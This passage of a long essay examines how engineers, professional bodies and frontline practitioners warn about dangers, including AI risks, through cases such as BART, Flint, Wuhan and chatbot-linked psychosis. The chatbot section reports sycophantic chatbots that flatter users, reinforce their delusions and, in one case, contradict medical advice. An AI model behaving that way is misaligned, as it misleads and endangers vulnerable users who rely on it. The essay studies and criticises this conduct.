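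| What the member must do | Report the signs | Disclose the factors promptly | Notify others |
| Who must hear | Not stated, though leaders presumably come first | Not stated | The employer or client, and "such other authority as may be appropriate" |
| Going further | It "may be necessary" to blow the whistle if leaders don't act | Not stated | Members may give technical opinions in public if they know the facts and the subject |

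The ACM clause requires members to report risks but leaves them to judge whether to blow the whistle, and the code warns that "capricious or misguided reporting of risks can itself be harmful". The ACM's earlier code had nearly the same clause, but it applied to dangers that might cause "serious personal or social damage". The current clause applies to any risk of harm, so it requires members to report more.

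The IEEE clause, as reproduced by Idaho State University, is the broadest. An IEEE member must disclose anything that "might" endanger the public, even without the convincing documents and good chance of success that De George required. But the clause doesn't specify who must be told, so a member could argue that telling her manager is enough.

The NSPE's clause is the most exact, and it directs engineers to an authority rather than to the press. Engineers must keep the confidences of past and present employers, except where the law or the code authorises disclosure. The NSPE's Board of Ethical Review considered the case of an engineer who learned of safety violations but kept quiet because he had agreed to keep his findings confidential. The board decided that his silence was unethical and that he should have told the public authorities. The appropriate authority is fairly obvious for an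 engineer who finds bad wiring in a block of flats, but much less obvious for a researcher who thinks her company's next model may be impossible to control.

No well-known case has tested whether the ACM would defend a member who followed its clause. The NSPE's ethics board can tell an engineer that she was right, which may comfort her but doesn't replace lost income. The IEEE has a record of defending members, beginning with three engineers who worked on a railway in California.

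### The BART engineers

Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) is a commuter railway around San Francisco whose trains run under automatic control. Stephen Unger, an engineer who later pressed the IEEE to act, describes in *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case* how managers dismissed three engineers' concerns about the project. Holger Hjortsvang and Max Blankenzee, who worked on the control system that Westinghouse was building, worried that nobody had set up a group of systems engineers to oversee the work. Managers told them "don't make trouble". Managers also ignored a third engineer, Robert Bruder, when he reported sloppy installation and testing.

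In November 1971 the three went in confidence to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board. He raised the safety of the control system at a board meeting without naming them, and the board rejected their position by a large majority. The managers soon worked out who had talked to him. According to Hjortsvang's account, reported by Friedlander, on 2 March 1972 the general manager, B. R. Stokes, fired all three on the spot and accused them of disloyalty.

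The engineers hadn't tried to warn the public. Hjortsvang said he had thought the worst thing for their proposals would be for Helix to "go public" with them. They lost their jobs for going as far as the board, which is what De George recommends.

BART began carrying passengers that September. Three weeks later a short circuit in a transistor corrupted a speed command, so a train sped up when it should have slowed down, and it crashed at Fremont station. A few people were hurt and nobody died. Unger thinks the crash decisively confirmed the engineers' concerns. One faulty part is weak evidence about a whole project, though a well-designed control system shouldn't let one faulty part speed up a train. Three distinguished engineers provided better evidence when they studied the railway for the California Senate and found the control system poorly engineered.

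Before the board meeting, Bruder, a licensed professional engineer, had asked the California Society of Professional Engineers for help. Two members of its local chapter looked into his claims and found them essentially correct, and after the firings the society sent the state senate a report on poor engineering at BART. Then some of the society's officers accused the chapter of unethical conduct, under a rule against criticising other engineers. The society's board rejected the charge and commended the chapter. But by the end of 1972 the society had withdrawn from the affair, apparently because of pressure from members who worked for the engineering firms in charge of the project.

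Later, on 25 March 1974, the IEEE's Committee on Social Implications of Technology voted unanimously that the institute should support engineers whose ethical conduct had put them in jeopardy, and that it should intervene for these three. IEEE Spectrum's *Key Milestones Missing From an Ethics Support Timeline on The Institute* reproduces the resolution, which suggested support such as mediation, investigation, litigation and public condemnation of unfair employers.

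The IEEE's directors chose something more modest. In January 1975 the institute filed an amicus curiae brief, a submission from someone who is not a party to the case, in the engineers' lawsuit against BART. The brief asked the court to rule that:

- professional ethics are relevant evidence;
- an engineer is obliged to protect the public;
- every engineer's contract contains an implied term that he will do so; and
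- an employer who dismisses him for protecting the public breaks that term.

This was a bold argument, because many American employers could then dismiss staff for almost any reason. In Hohfeld's terms, it would have given engineers a claim against dismissal but not an immunity from it, so BART would have owed the three men damages but would not have had to reinstate them. The IEEE was defending a principle that also served its members' interests. It avoided saying in the brief that the three men had been right about the trains, and left them to argue the facts themselves.

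No court ruled on the argument in the engineers' case. They had sued for $885,000 and, shortly after the IEEE filed the brief, accepted a settlement reported at $75,000. Unger says lawyers have used the brief's legal ideas in later cases. The engineers took between one and two years to rebuild their careers.

### How the IEEE stopped defending its members

In 1978 the IEEE set up a committee to discipline members who broke its code and support those who suffered for keeping it. Its first case concerned Virginia Edgerton, who lost her job after telling the head of a New York police dispatch project that its service might get worse, according to ETHW's *IEEE's Concerned Ethics Volunteers CEV*. The IEEE's board agreed to support her in 1979. The committee didn't publicise the decision, but the one that had taken up the BART case did.

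Unger's *Salvador Castro* describes another case. Castro, an engineer at a company that made a respirator for babies, found in late 1995 that a misplaced valve could put dangerous pressure on an infant's lungs. Several hundred of the machines were already in use, and moving the valve would have fixed the fault. Months later the company had done nothing, so Castro said he would go to the Food and Drug Administration if it didn't act. The company fired him in March 1996. An expert Unger consulted confirmed the defect, and the IEEE's board authorised its lawyers to meet Castro's about possibly filing another amicus brief.

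Elden (2015), in *An Input to the Task Force To Restore IEEE Ethics Advice*, counts these and BART as the three major cases in which the IEEE supported an engineer. In all three, the help came after the employer had fired the engineer.

Starting in 1997, the IEEE's leaders ended its ethics hotline, legal support fund and regular articles on ethics. In 2005 the board added a line to the ethics committee's manual forbidding the committee to get involved in "employee-employer disputes". Walter Elden, who had served on the committee, asked whether this meant only disputes about pay and conditions. A senior manager told him that it covered ethical disputes too. Elden also heard from a former chair of the committee, who said that no such dispute had reached it in his six years there.

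Most of this history comes from Elden, Unger and other members who campaigned to restore the services, so it isn't neutral. They say the board never published its reasons. Elden suspects the directors wanted to protect employers, but they may also have worried about the cost of lawsuits, or doubted that a committee of volunteers could find out what had happened inside a company.

The IEEE requires members to disclose dangers promptly, but its rules no longer clearly support those who are punished for it. Its 2017 policies still contained a procedure for members who suffered for following its code. They had to send a notarised request within two years, and the committee then had 120 days to investigate. A later edition of the policies still lists "Ethical Support". But the IEEE doesn't accept reports about members' employers through its reporting line, and it tells members who need help with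 an employer to find their own lawyer or consult the employer, which Castro had already done. An AI researcher who belongs to the IEEE therefore has little reason to expect its help if her company fires her for disclosing a danger.

### What professional bodies have said about AI

Health professionals raised the subject of extinction before most professional bodies did. In May 2023 Frederik Federspiel and colleagues published *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence* in *BMJ Global Health*. They warned that people could misuse AI to manipulate voters, build autonomous weapons and replace workers, and that AI able to improve itself might threaten humanity. Citing doctors' campaigns against nuclear weapons as a precedent, they called for a moratorium on developing self-improving general AI until governments could regulate it. No government adopted one. The BMA's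 inquiry into nuclear war could use existing figures, such as the number of hospital beds, but the 2023 article had to rely on other people's research about systems that did not exist. Federspiel and his colleagues also had no mandate from their profession.

The American Psychological Association (APA) has since focused on a much narrower risk, that of people using chatbots in place of therapists. In early 2025 it urged the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to investigate chatbots that present themselves as therapists. The APA's chief executive, Arthur Evans, cited lawsuits over two teenagers who had used the Character.AI service. One, a 14-year-old in Florida, had killed himself, and the other had become hostile and violent towards his parents. Evans argued that these chatbots tend to reinforce users' beliefs, whereas a trained therapist would sometimes challenge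 them. In November 2025 the APA issued a health advisory saying that people should not rely on chatbots or wellness apps in place of qualified care.

Character.AI said it already told users its characters weren't real people. The APA thought these notices were too weak to dispel the illusion that they were. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children. Character.AI then barred under-18s from open-ended chats. Bereaved parents, journalists and legislators had also been pressing for action, so the APA can claim only part of the credit.

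Two lawsuits can't establish how often chatbots harm people, and psychologists have a commercial interest in discouraging a cheap rival. The APA's complaint was still easy to act on, because the law generally reserves the title "psychologist" for licensed people. Officials didn't need to understand how AI works to see what was wrong with presenting a chatbot as a psychologist.

Doctors' associations have mostly kept to AI in medicine. In June 2025 the American Medical Association called for clinical AI tools to come with explanations that doctors can follow and with data on safety and effectiveness. It wanted an independent third party, not the developer, to decide whether an explanation was good enough. The policy mainly guides the association's lobbying, and developers don't have to follow it.

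The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scientific society for AI research, surveyed its community for its report on the future of AI research, published in March 2025. About 76 per cent of the 475 respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up existing methods would produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. This contradicted the more confident claims of AI companies, but it was hardly a warning about AI risks. About 70 per cent also opposed halting research on general AI until people could fully control it.

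People who answer surveys aren't a random sample of a field, and opinions formed in early 2025 may have changed a good deal since, because the systems have improved so quickly. The AAAI was reporting opinions, not asking companies to do anything, so they didn't have to answer it. But unlike a signed letter, the survey showed the public how many respondents disagreed.

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, a few days before a summit of governments there. Its president, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, has warned for years that people may lose control of advanced AI. The association called on governments, researchers and the public to make AI safe. At the summit, US Vice-President JD Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. He wasn't replying to the association in particular, but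 he rejected its priorities. Like Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility in the 1980s, the association attracts people who already share its concern, so its statements are weak evidence of what the whole field believes.

The two largest computing and engineering societies have been more general. Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* reports that the ACM's 2018 code calls for "extraordinary" care with machine learning. Under the code, if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers must reassess them often or not deploy it. Taken strictly, this is a demanding rule for frontier models, whose makers regularly find abilities they didn't expect. But a company can say that it already reassesses the risks, and the code doesn't define how often is enough. Like the ACM's 1984 statement, the code doesn't require any particular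 company to respond.

According to IEEE's *Policy Positions*, the institute's directors approve positions on behalf of its members worldwide, and smaller units may speak within their own field if they don't contradict those positions. The successor to the committee that took up the BART case planned the institute's first Ethics Week for 12–20 September 2026, the same month Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. IEEE SSIT's *Announcing IEEE Ethics Week 2026* describes the aim as highlighting ethical issues and ways to address them "with a unified voice". This is worthwhile, but it is not in itself a public warning, and it gives companies and governments nothing they would need to deny.

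### Should they speak when members disagree?

One view is that a society should keep quiet about catastrophic risk until its members agree. Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the field's most distinguished researchers, disagree about whether AI might escape human control. A society that endorsed either man's opinion would misrepresent many of its members and lose trust that it may need for a question it can answer. Members who think the danger is remote might also leave, making the society less representative of the field.

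Waiting for the field to agree gives a veto to whoever is hardest to convince. Meanwhile, companies and governments keep making confident statements without waiting.

A society can avoid much of this problem by reporting the disagreement. It could say, for example, that a third of its members think a catastrophe is likely enough to justify new law and half do not, and explain what evidence divides them. Such a statement would contradict officials who claim that experts aren't worried and campaigners who claim that they all are. The IEEE's 2017 policies on public statements already had a heading for minority views. The BMA did something similar in 1983, when its delegates endorsed the findings about hospitals but declined to take a side on disarmament.

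Company influence is harder to deal with. Technology companies employ many of the people best qualified to sit on these societies' committees, and they sponsor the main AI conferences. Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI's report, works for IBM. The report published its survey results and drew on many academics, so her job doesn't discredit it, but readers are entitled to know about it. The California engineers' society apparently dropped the BART affair under pressure from members with such jobs, which is a warning of how much influence employers can have.

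Excluding everyone with a company connection would remove much of the recent knowledge along with the bias. It would also wrongly assume that company money always biases people towards reassurance. A better rule is to let company employees give evidence, provided they disclose their interests, but keep them out of the final vote on any statement about their own employer's products. The NSPE's code already bars members from making technical arguments that interested parties have inspired or paid for unless they first name those parties and reveal any interest of their own. Societies that depend on sponsors should also publish the amounts they receive.

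### Should AI developers need a licence?

People use the word "licence" for two different proposals, one for companies and one for individuals. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license companies' AI efforts above a certain level of capability and be able to take the licence away. The British Computer Society has recommended that people who do high-stakes work in AI should be registered professionals who meet independent standards of competence and ethics.

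People in computing have argued about licensing individuals before. In 1999 the ACM's council opposed licensing software engineers because it considered this premature and thought it wouldn't make software more reliable. David Parnas, who had resigned from the Star Wars panel, was among those who favoured licensing. The United States introduced a licensing exam in software engineering in 2013, but only 81 people had taken it when the organisers announced its end. They held it for the last time in 2019. Employers didn't require the licence, so engineers had little reason to get one.

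The case for a personal licence is strongest if the law also requires a signature. Suppose nobody could release a frontier model until a licensed safety engineer had signed a statement that it met a published standard. The engineer could then stop a dangerous release by refusing to sign, without going to the newspapers. Her company could still dismiss her, but it would have to find another licensed engineer willing to risk her own licence by signing.

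Licensing depends on having a standard to certify against, and there isn't one for the gravest risks. Nobody knows how to show that a very capable AI model will stay under control, as engineers can show how much load a steel beam will bear. An examination would therefore test candidates on methods that might not work, and the public could mistake a licensed practitioner's signature for proof that a model is safe. Licensing makes more sense at present for narrower jobs, such as securing a model against theft or checking that a company ran the tests it promised.

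Licensing could also make warnings harder to give. Mats Järlström, an Oregon man trained in electronics, disputed the formula for timing yellow traffic lights after his wife got a ticket. The state's engineering board fined him $500 for practising engineering without a licence. He sued, and in 2018 a federal court held that Oregon could not stop him from calling himself an engineer. A licensing board for AI could make the same mistake with an unlicensed outsider who criticises a model, or threaten a licensed insider for saying more than the board thinks she can prove. Any licensing law should therefore cover the release of systems and leave people free to talk about them. It should also specify what happens when an employer dismisses someone for refusing to sign, since BART fired Bruder even though he held a licence.

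## Frontline practitioners who see harm first

Professional bodies usually take months to reach a position. A doctor, nurse or teacher may notice a danger sooner because they meet the people it has hurt, while officials mostly see totals and test results. The developer of a chatbot can read what a user typed but seldom learns whether he ended up in hospital. The psychiatrist who admits him can also ask his family what he was like before he became ill.

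A psychiatrist who sees psychosis in chatbot users has only weak evidence that chatbots caused it, and she can't easily strengthen that evidence. Suppose a city's hospitals admit 150 people a year with a first episode of psychosis, a state in which someone loses touch with reality, and half the city's people of similar age use chatbots. Even if chatbots have no effect, about 75 of those patients will be chatbot users. A psychiatrist who asks about chatbots will therefore find many such cases, some with alarming transcripts. To learn whether chatbots are a cause, she needs to know how many similar people use them and stay well, and how many fall ill without using them.

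She also sees a selected group of patients, who come to her because something went wrong. Once she is known for an unusual kind of case, colleagues send her more like it. If she has only five or ten cases, missing a drug habit or family history in two of them can change her conclusion.

### Blood tests in Flint

In April 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, under a state-appointed manager, stopped buying treated water from Detroit and began drawing water from the Flint River. Nobody added the chemicals that keep water from corroding pipes, so lead leached out of the plumbing. Lead damages children's brains, and doctors know of no safe level. Residents complained for months. In June 2015 Miguel Del Toral of the federal Environmental Protection Agency criticised the lack of corrosion treatment in an internal memo. After the memo leaked, Brad Wurfel, a spokesman for the state's environment department,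 said anyone worried about lead in Flint's water could "relax".

Bridge Michigan has compiled the officials' emails from those months. In July the governor's chief of staff complained that the state was brushing off frightened residents, so the health department examined its records of children's blood tests. Cristin Larder, an epidemiologist there, found that the summer after the switch was the only period well outside the normal range, and wrote that it warranted further investigation. Her colleagues thought it was the usual summer peak, which they attributed to open windows disturbing old paint. The department accepted this explanation without doing the analysis that could have ruled it out. It was reasonable to suspect a seasonal cause, since blood lead in Flint does vary with the seasons, as *Children's Blood Lead Seasonality in Flint, Michigan (USA)* (Laidlaw, Filippelli and colleagues,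 2016) describes.

Mona Hanna-Attisha, a paediatrician at Hurley Medical Center in Flint, couldn't get recent state records, so she used her hospital's. Her slides, *Pediatric Lead Exposure in Flint, MI*, compare young children tested between 1 January and 15 September 2013 with those tested in the same period of 2015. Comparing the same months controlled for seasonal variation in blood lead. The table gives the share of children with elevated levels, defined as about 5 micrograms per decilitre or more.

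| Where the children lived | Tests, 2013 and 2015 | Elevated, 2013 | Elevated, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Flint postal districts with high lead in the water | 394 and 348 | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| Rest of Flint | 512 and 492 | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| All of Flint | 906 and 840 | 2.1% | 4.0% |
| Surrounding county | 943 and 727 | 0.6% | 1.0% |

These percentages are based on few children. In all of Flint, about 19 had elevated levels before the switch and about 34 after it. The share rose outside the city too, but only from about 6 children to about 7, which could easily be chance. The most persuasive feature of the data is that the increase was largest in the districts with the most lead in the tap water. Paint dust could explain that only if it had suddenly got worse in the same places.

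Hanna-Attisha presented the figures at a press conference on 24 September 2015. Wesley Priem, a manager at the health department, wrote to a colleague that the affair involved "a little science and a lot of politics". That afternoon Robert Scott, who managed the department's lead data, tried to reproduce her figures. He also found an increase, though a smaller one, and remarked that this was surely not for the public. On 28 September the press quoted Wurfel as saying the controversy was turning into "near hysteria". That morning Nick Lyon, the health department's director, asked his staff for an analysis so that he could make "a strong statement with a demonstration of proof" that the children's lead levels were normal.

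The department confirmed her findings on 1 October, a week after the press conference. Governor Rick Snyder announced water filters and more testing the next day, and on 16 October Flint went back to Detroit's water.

The state reversed so quickly mainly because others could repeat her analysis. Its own analysis had included everyone under 16, though doctors seldom test children older than five, and had treated the city as a whole. When its staff used her age group, removed children who lived outside the city and sorted the rest by postal district, they got her result. The state was also under pressure. The *Detroit Free Press* reanalysed the figures the state had released to refute her and found that they supported her. Genesee County, which includes Flint, threatened to seek an independent evaluation and declare an emergency. Marc Edwards, an engineer at Virginia Tech, had already tested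 water from 252 homes and found enough lead to explain the children's results.

Michigan Public's *Flint task force report says Gov. Snyder relied on bad information* (2016) reports that an official task force later concluded that the governor's office had kept trusting the two departments despite outside experts and months of complaints. Hanna-Attisha succeeded where the residents had failed partly because she had numbers, and partly because her hospital let her use its records and present the results under its name. A doctor whose employer had refused would have had only her impression that more children had lead in their blood.

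Later research supported her, with qualifications. In a revised analysis, *Elevated Blood Lead Levels in Children*, Hanna-Attisha, LaChance and colleagues (2016) found that the share of Flint children with elevated levels rose from 2.4% to 4.9%. Kennedy, Yard and colleagues (2016) checked the state's records for the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Their paper, *Blood Lead Levels Among Children Aged <6 Years*, reported a rise from 3.1% to 5.0% in the first eight months after the switch, with the odds of an elevated result still 46% higher after adjusting for age and season. For most of 2015, the period Hanna-Attisha had studied, the share was 3.9%, which was not a statistically significant increase from before the switch. Many families had probably turned to bottled water by then because of a separate warning that January about disinfectant by-products.

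The average child's exposure may also have risen less than the headlines implied. *The Effects of the Flint water crisis on the educational outcomes* cites an estimate that blood lead rose by about 0.5 micrograms per decilitre, roughly the normal difference between winter and summer, though some Flint doctors think blood tests understate how much lead children swallowed. *Did a Nocebo Effect Contribute to the Rise in Special Education Enrollment* considers whether the alarm itself did harm, with more children entering special education because the adults around them expected damage. Hanna-Attisha was right that the water was dangerous, but how much damage it did is still disputed.

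### Li Wenliang's message to his colleagues

On 30 December 2019, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, China, told a private chat group of former medical classmates that seven people linked to a seafood market had SARS, a dangerous disease that had caused an epidemic in 2003. He advised his classmates to protect their families. According to *Social Media User Behavior and Emotions during Crisis Events*, he added an hour later that the infection was a coronavirus and that laboratories were still identifying the type. He had asked the group not to pass the news on, but screenshots spread across the internet.

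On 3 January the police reprimanded Li. *Truth Distancing?*, an article on censorship during the pandemic, reports that they made him sign a document admitting that he had "seriously disrupted social order". Chinese regulations punish people for spreading rumours, but the law doesn't define a rumour. Li went back to work, caught the virus and died on 7 February.

The disease was not SARS, so an official who took Li's message literally could call it false. On 28 January the Supreme People's Court considered this reasoning in a microblog post about eight people whom the Wuhan police had accused of spreading rumours. Most accounts include Li among the eight. The court vindicated them, according to *Communication Mechanisms and Implications of the COVID-19 Risk Event*. It reasoned that it might have been fortunate if people had believed the rumour and started wearing masks. On the day Li died,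 the government sent investigators to Wuhan. In March they found that the police had acted improperly, and the police withdrew the reprimand and apologised to his family.

He sent his message to colleagues and asked them to keep it to themselves, so it was not a public warning until strangers published it. He did not address the public himself until the end of January, when he described the reprimand online. He had not formally reported anything to the authorities either. Li, Cui and Zhang (2020), in *Who Was the First Doctor to Report the COVID-19 Outbreak in Wuhan*, credit the first report to Zhang Jixian, who had dealt with suspected SARS patients in 2003. On 26 December she noticed something unusual in the lung scans of an elderly couple and insisted on scanning their son too.

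Zhang used the official channel, but three weeks later the public still knew little about the danger. On 20 January the scientist Zhong Nanshan confirmed on television that people were infecting one another, which contradicted what Wuhan's health commission had been saying.

A right to warn that covers only statements to the public would not have protected Li, because he was discussing work with other doctors. Practitioners often need to compare cases privately before any of them has enough to justify a public statement. If the police or a hospital can punish them for that, there may never be a public warning. Ai Fen, the emergency doctor whose photograph of a test report had reached Li through colleagues, got a severe reprimand from her hospital. She later said she regretted not having kept "screaming out at the top of my voice".

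### Delusions and chatbots

In August 2025 Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, wrote on X that he had seen 12 people hospitalized that year after losing touch with reality because of AI. He explained that the chatbot was not the only cause, and that his patients had other vulnerabilities. As is typical of public warnings from frontline practitioners, his gave a number of patients but no total to compare it with. While the American Psychological Association was objecting to chatbots that posed as therapists, psychiatrists like Sakata were worried about ordinary chatbots.

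Some psychiatrists had expected the problem. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist, suggested in 2023 that realistic conversations with a chatbot could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. The suspected cause is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users and flatter them. If a user says that his neighbours are sending coded messages, a sycophantic chatbot may help him interpret them, whereas a friend would probably object.

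The published cases show why it is hard to go further than suspicion. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a man of 19 who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. Six weeks of medication helped little, and he began to spend most evenings alone with a chatbot. His delusions came before this heavy use, so it can't have started them. It may have kept them going, or he may have turned to the chatbot because he was ill and avoiding everyone else.

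In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) had better evidence of what the chatbot did because they obtained extracts from the conversations. Their patient, a man in his 30s, came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. The chatbot had appeared to confirm his delusions and had contradicted medical advice. Such behaviour is a serious fault in a product, whatever caused the illness. But his doctors said drugs had triggered the episode, and nobody can say how he would have fared without the chatbot. Shah and Morrin note that most earlier accounts of this kind had come from the news media.

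Reviews of such reports can't make up for what the reports lack. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review from July 2026, lists an expert commentary as case 21 and another literature review as case 22, so the number of cases listed is not the number of patients. According to *The Parallel Consultation*, published the following month, the evidence so far can suggest how chatbots might reinforce delusions but can't establish that they cause or worsen psychosis. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) call their account of the mechanism provisional, but they think it is enough to start planning clinical and regulatory safeguards.

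In *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, Carlbring and Andersson (2025) are more sceptical about the label. People with psychosis have long built books, films and new technologies into their delusions, so it is unsurprising that chatbots now appear in them. But Carlbring and Andersson also accept that a chatbot, unlike a film, may reinforce a delusion by agreeing with what the person has just said.

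Østergaard's group searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one Danish region and found 38 whose chatbot use had apparently harmed them, for example by worsening delusions or suicidal thoughts. The low count is evidence against chatbots having seriously harmed a large share of psychiatric patients. The records also confirm that doctors other than the few who publish case reports were noting harm. The true number was probably higher than 38, because a doctor who never asks about chatbots has nothing to write down.

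### What 0.07% of users means

OpenAI can examine conversations from all its users, which no psychiatrist can do. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), it estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit indications of possible suicidal planning or intent, and another 0.15%, some of them the same people, seemed unusually attached to the chatbot.

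The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applied these percentages to about 800 million weekly users:

0.0007 × 800 million = 560,000

0.0015 × 800 million = 1.2 million

So a sign that appears in seven of every ten thousand users would appear in more people than live in many large cities. The company called such conversations "extremely rare", which is true of the percentage but gives little sense of how many people that is.

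Not all of the 560,000 were ill. OpenAI warns that a system for detecting something rare will also flag people who don't have it. In an invented example, 100 out of a million users are in a psychotic or manic crisis. A detector finds 90 of them but also wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else, about 600 people. It has flagged 690 people, or about 0.07% of users, and only 90 of them are in crisis. A detector can also miss people, so the true number might be lower or higher than OpenAI's estimate.

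Even a perfect count would not show whether the chatbot harmed or helped anyone. About one American adult in twenty reports serious thoughts of suicide in the course of a year, so a product with hundreds of millions of users will receive many messages about suicide even if it is harmless. The 0.15% may include people who became suicidal partly because of a chatbot, but it also includes people who were already desperate and wanted someone to talk to, some of whom the chatbot may have persuaded to call a friend. To separate these groups, researchers would have to follow users over time and compare them with similar people who don't use chatbots, or compare users to whom the company had randomly assigned different versions.

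OpenAI said that mental distress exists in every society and that ChatGPT could offer a supportive space while guiding people towards human help. It had worked with more than 170 clinicians on an update to its model, and estimated that answers falling short of its standards had become 65 to 80% less common. In a deliberately difficult test on conversations involving psychosis, mania and similar conditions, its automated graders passed 92% of the new model's answers, compared with 27% for the previous model, which the public had been using since August.

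These figures measure the answers, not what happened to the people who received them. The clinicians who graded the answers agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time, so what counts as a good answer is partly a matter of opinion. The company also chose the test, marked it and announced the result. Outsiders could not check the improvement against hospital admissions, though it may well be real.

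### Nurses and hospital software

Nurses' warnings about AI mostly concern software that predicts which patients will get worse or how much care each one needs. In 2023 Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, told the *Wall Street Journal* about an alert that her patient had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She was sure the alert was wrong, because leukaemia can produce similar blood results. Hospital rules still required her to take blood unless a doctor approved an exception, and she could face discipline if she overrode the alert and was wrong.

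Nurses' unions have made similar complaints. In April 2024 members of the California Nurses Association protested outside a Kaiser Permanente hospital in San Francisco against what they considered untested AI. National Nurses United, the largest American nurses' union, surveyed more than 2,300 nurses and members early that year. About half said their employer used software to work out how ill patients were, and about two thirds of those said its ratings didn't match their own judgement.

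The people who answered were not a random sample, and a union has an interest in resisting software that hospitals could use to justify employing fewer nurses. Also, when a nurse and a program disagree, either could be wrong. Independent researchers can find out which was right by comparing the program's predictions with what happened to the patients. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan did this in 2021 for a widely used sepsis model made by Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software. Over 38,455 hospital stays, the model missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, yet it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. This supports the nurses' distrust of sepsis alerts but doesn't show whether their other complaints are right.

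Many hospitals tell staff to refer reporters to a press office, and a practitioner who ignores such a rule can be punished. In March 2020 Ming Lin, an emergency doctor in Bellingham, Washington, lost his post after publicly criticising his hospital's precautions against the coronavirus. Hospitals have a good reason to stop staff from discussing patients, but a much weaker one to stop a nurse from saying that a program raises too many false alarms. A union can protect her by publishing her complaint among hundreds of others, but this removes the details needed to investigate it, such as the ward, the date and the program.

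### When a report should lead to an inquiry

Officials can investigate a practitioner's report without believing it. The rule for judging whether a warning is worth its cost applies here too. Suppose a danger would do £1,000 million of damage and acting on the report would prevent 10% of it. If acting means withdrawing the product, which would cost £200 million if the danger weren't real, officials would need to think the danger at least 67% likely. If it means an inquiry that costs £2 million, about 2% is enough, provided the inquiry is likely to lead to effective action if the danger is real. A handful of cases can easily justify an estimate of 2% but can seldom justify one of 67%.

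A health or safety authority should therefore open an inquiry when a practitioner's report meets these conditions:

- the harm is serious, and many people use or are exposed to the suspected cause;
- she separates what she observed from what she infers, and there is a plausible way for the one to have caused the other;
- either practitioners elsewhere have independently seen something similar, or the harm could spread too fast to wait for them; and
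- somebody holds records that could settle the question, and she can't get them.

Flint met all of these by September 2015. Zhang's three patients would have met them because an infection can spread while doctors look for a fourth case. The reports about chatbots and psychosis met them by early 2026, when doctors in several countries had described similar cases. OpenAI holds the chat records and health services hold the admission records, so neither can answer the question alone. An authority with the power to obtain both, under strict privacy rules, could answer it.

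Andrew Wakefield's report on the measles vaccine would probably have met the conditions too. That is acceptable, because vaccination could have continued during an inquiry. But an inquiry is useful only if it can either confirm or reject the warning. The people who gave the reassurance should not run it, as they did in Michigan when Lyon ordered his proof. Those who do run it should publish their method so that the practitioner can check their work.

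## Safety researchers outside the companies

A researcher who wants to study an unreleased AI model has to get it from the company building it, whereas the paediatrician in Flint could use blood tests her own hospital held. The company can attach conditions to what the researcher publishes, and whoever funds her work can stop paying. Scientists who studied radiation for the US government had similar problems half a century ago.

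### Gofman and Tamplin

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was responsible for both promoting nuclear power and making it safe. It funded much of the research on radiation, including a programme at the Livermore laboratory in California, which the University of California ran for the AEC. John Gofman, a chemist and physician, directed the programme from 1963, and Arthur Tamplin, a biophysicist, led one of its groups.

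Federal rules allowed an average dose to the population of 0.17 rem a year (the rem is a unit of radiation dose). At a conference in San Francisco in October 1969, the two men estimated how many cancers would follow if every American received that much. Calabrese, in *The Gofman-Tamplin Cancer Risk Controversy*, sets out their reasoning:

- 0.17 rem a year for 30 years comes to about 5 rem.
- If each rem raises the cancer rate by 1%, 5 rem raises it by 5%.
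- About 280 Americans in every 100,000 developed cancer each year, and 5% of 280 is 14.
- Among roughly 100 million Americans over 30, that makes 14,000 extra cancers a year. They added 2,000 because young children are more sensitive.

The total is 16,000, though Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, gives their figure as 17,000. They soon raised it to 32,000 by assuming that radiation was twice as dangerous. They first asked the government to cut the limit at least tenfold, and later wanted it cut to zero.

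The weakest step was the 1% figure, which Gofman and Tamplin based on people who had received about 100 rem or more, assuming that harm shrinks in proportion to the dose. AEC staff replied that a small dose spread over years probably does less damage than this assumption implies. They also pointed out that the limit applied at the boundary of a nuclear plant, so the whole country could not receive that dose. An AEC commissioner estimated that all the plants in operation, under construction or planned would together cause less than one extra cancer a year.

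Gofman and Tamplin based their estimate of 32,000 on the dose the rules permitted, and they admitted that nobody was receiving anything like that much. The commissioner based his estimate of less than one on the dose the plants were likely to produce. The AEC's regulatory staff already thought the rules were too loose and was proposing to make them more than ten times stricter, although the colleagues who wrote the rebuttals seem not to have known this.

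The commissioners considered making laboratory scientists clear their public statements with the AEC. The chairman, Glenn Seaborg, who had once taught Gofman, argued against it, and they decided to leave the criticism to other scientists. But Roger Batzel, an associate director at Livermore, pressed Tamplin to change a paper he was about to give at a scientific meeting. Walker calls this censorship indefensible, though the version Tamplin delivered was still forceful. Gofman became abusive. He said of AEC officials that there was not "a shred of honesty in any one of them", and the laboratory's director told him to stop sending libellous letters or leave.

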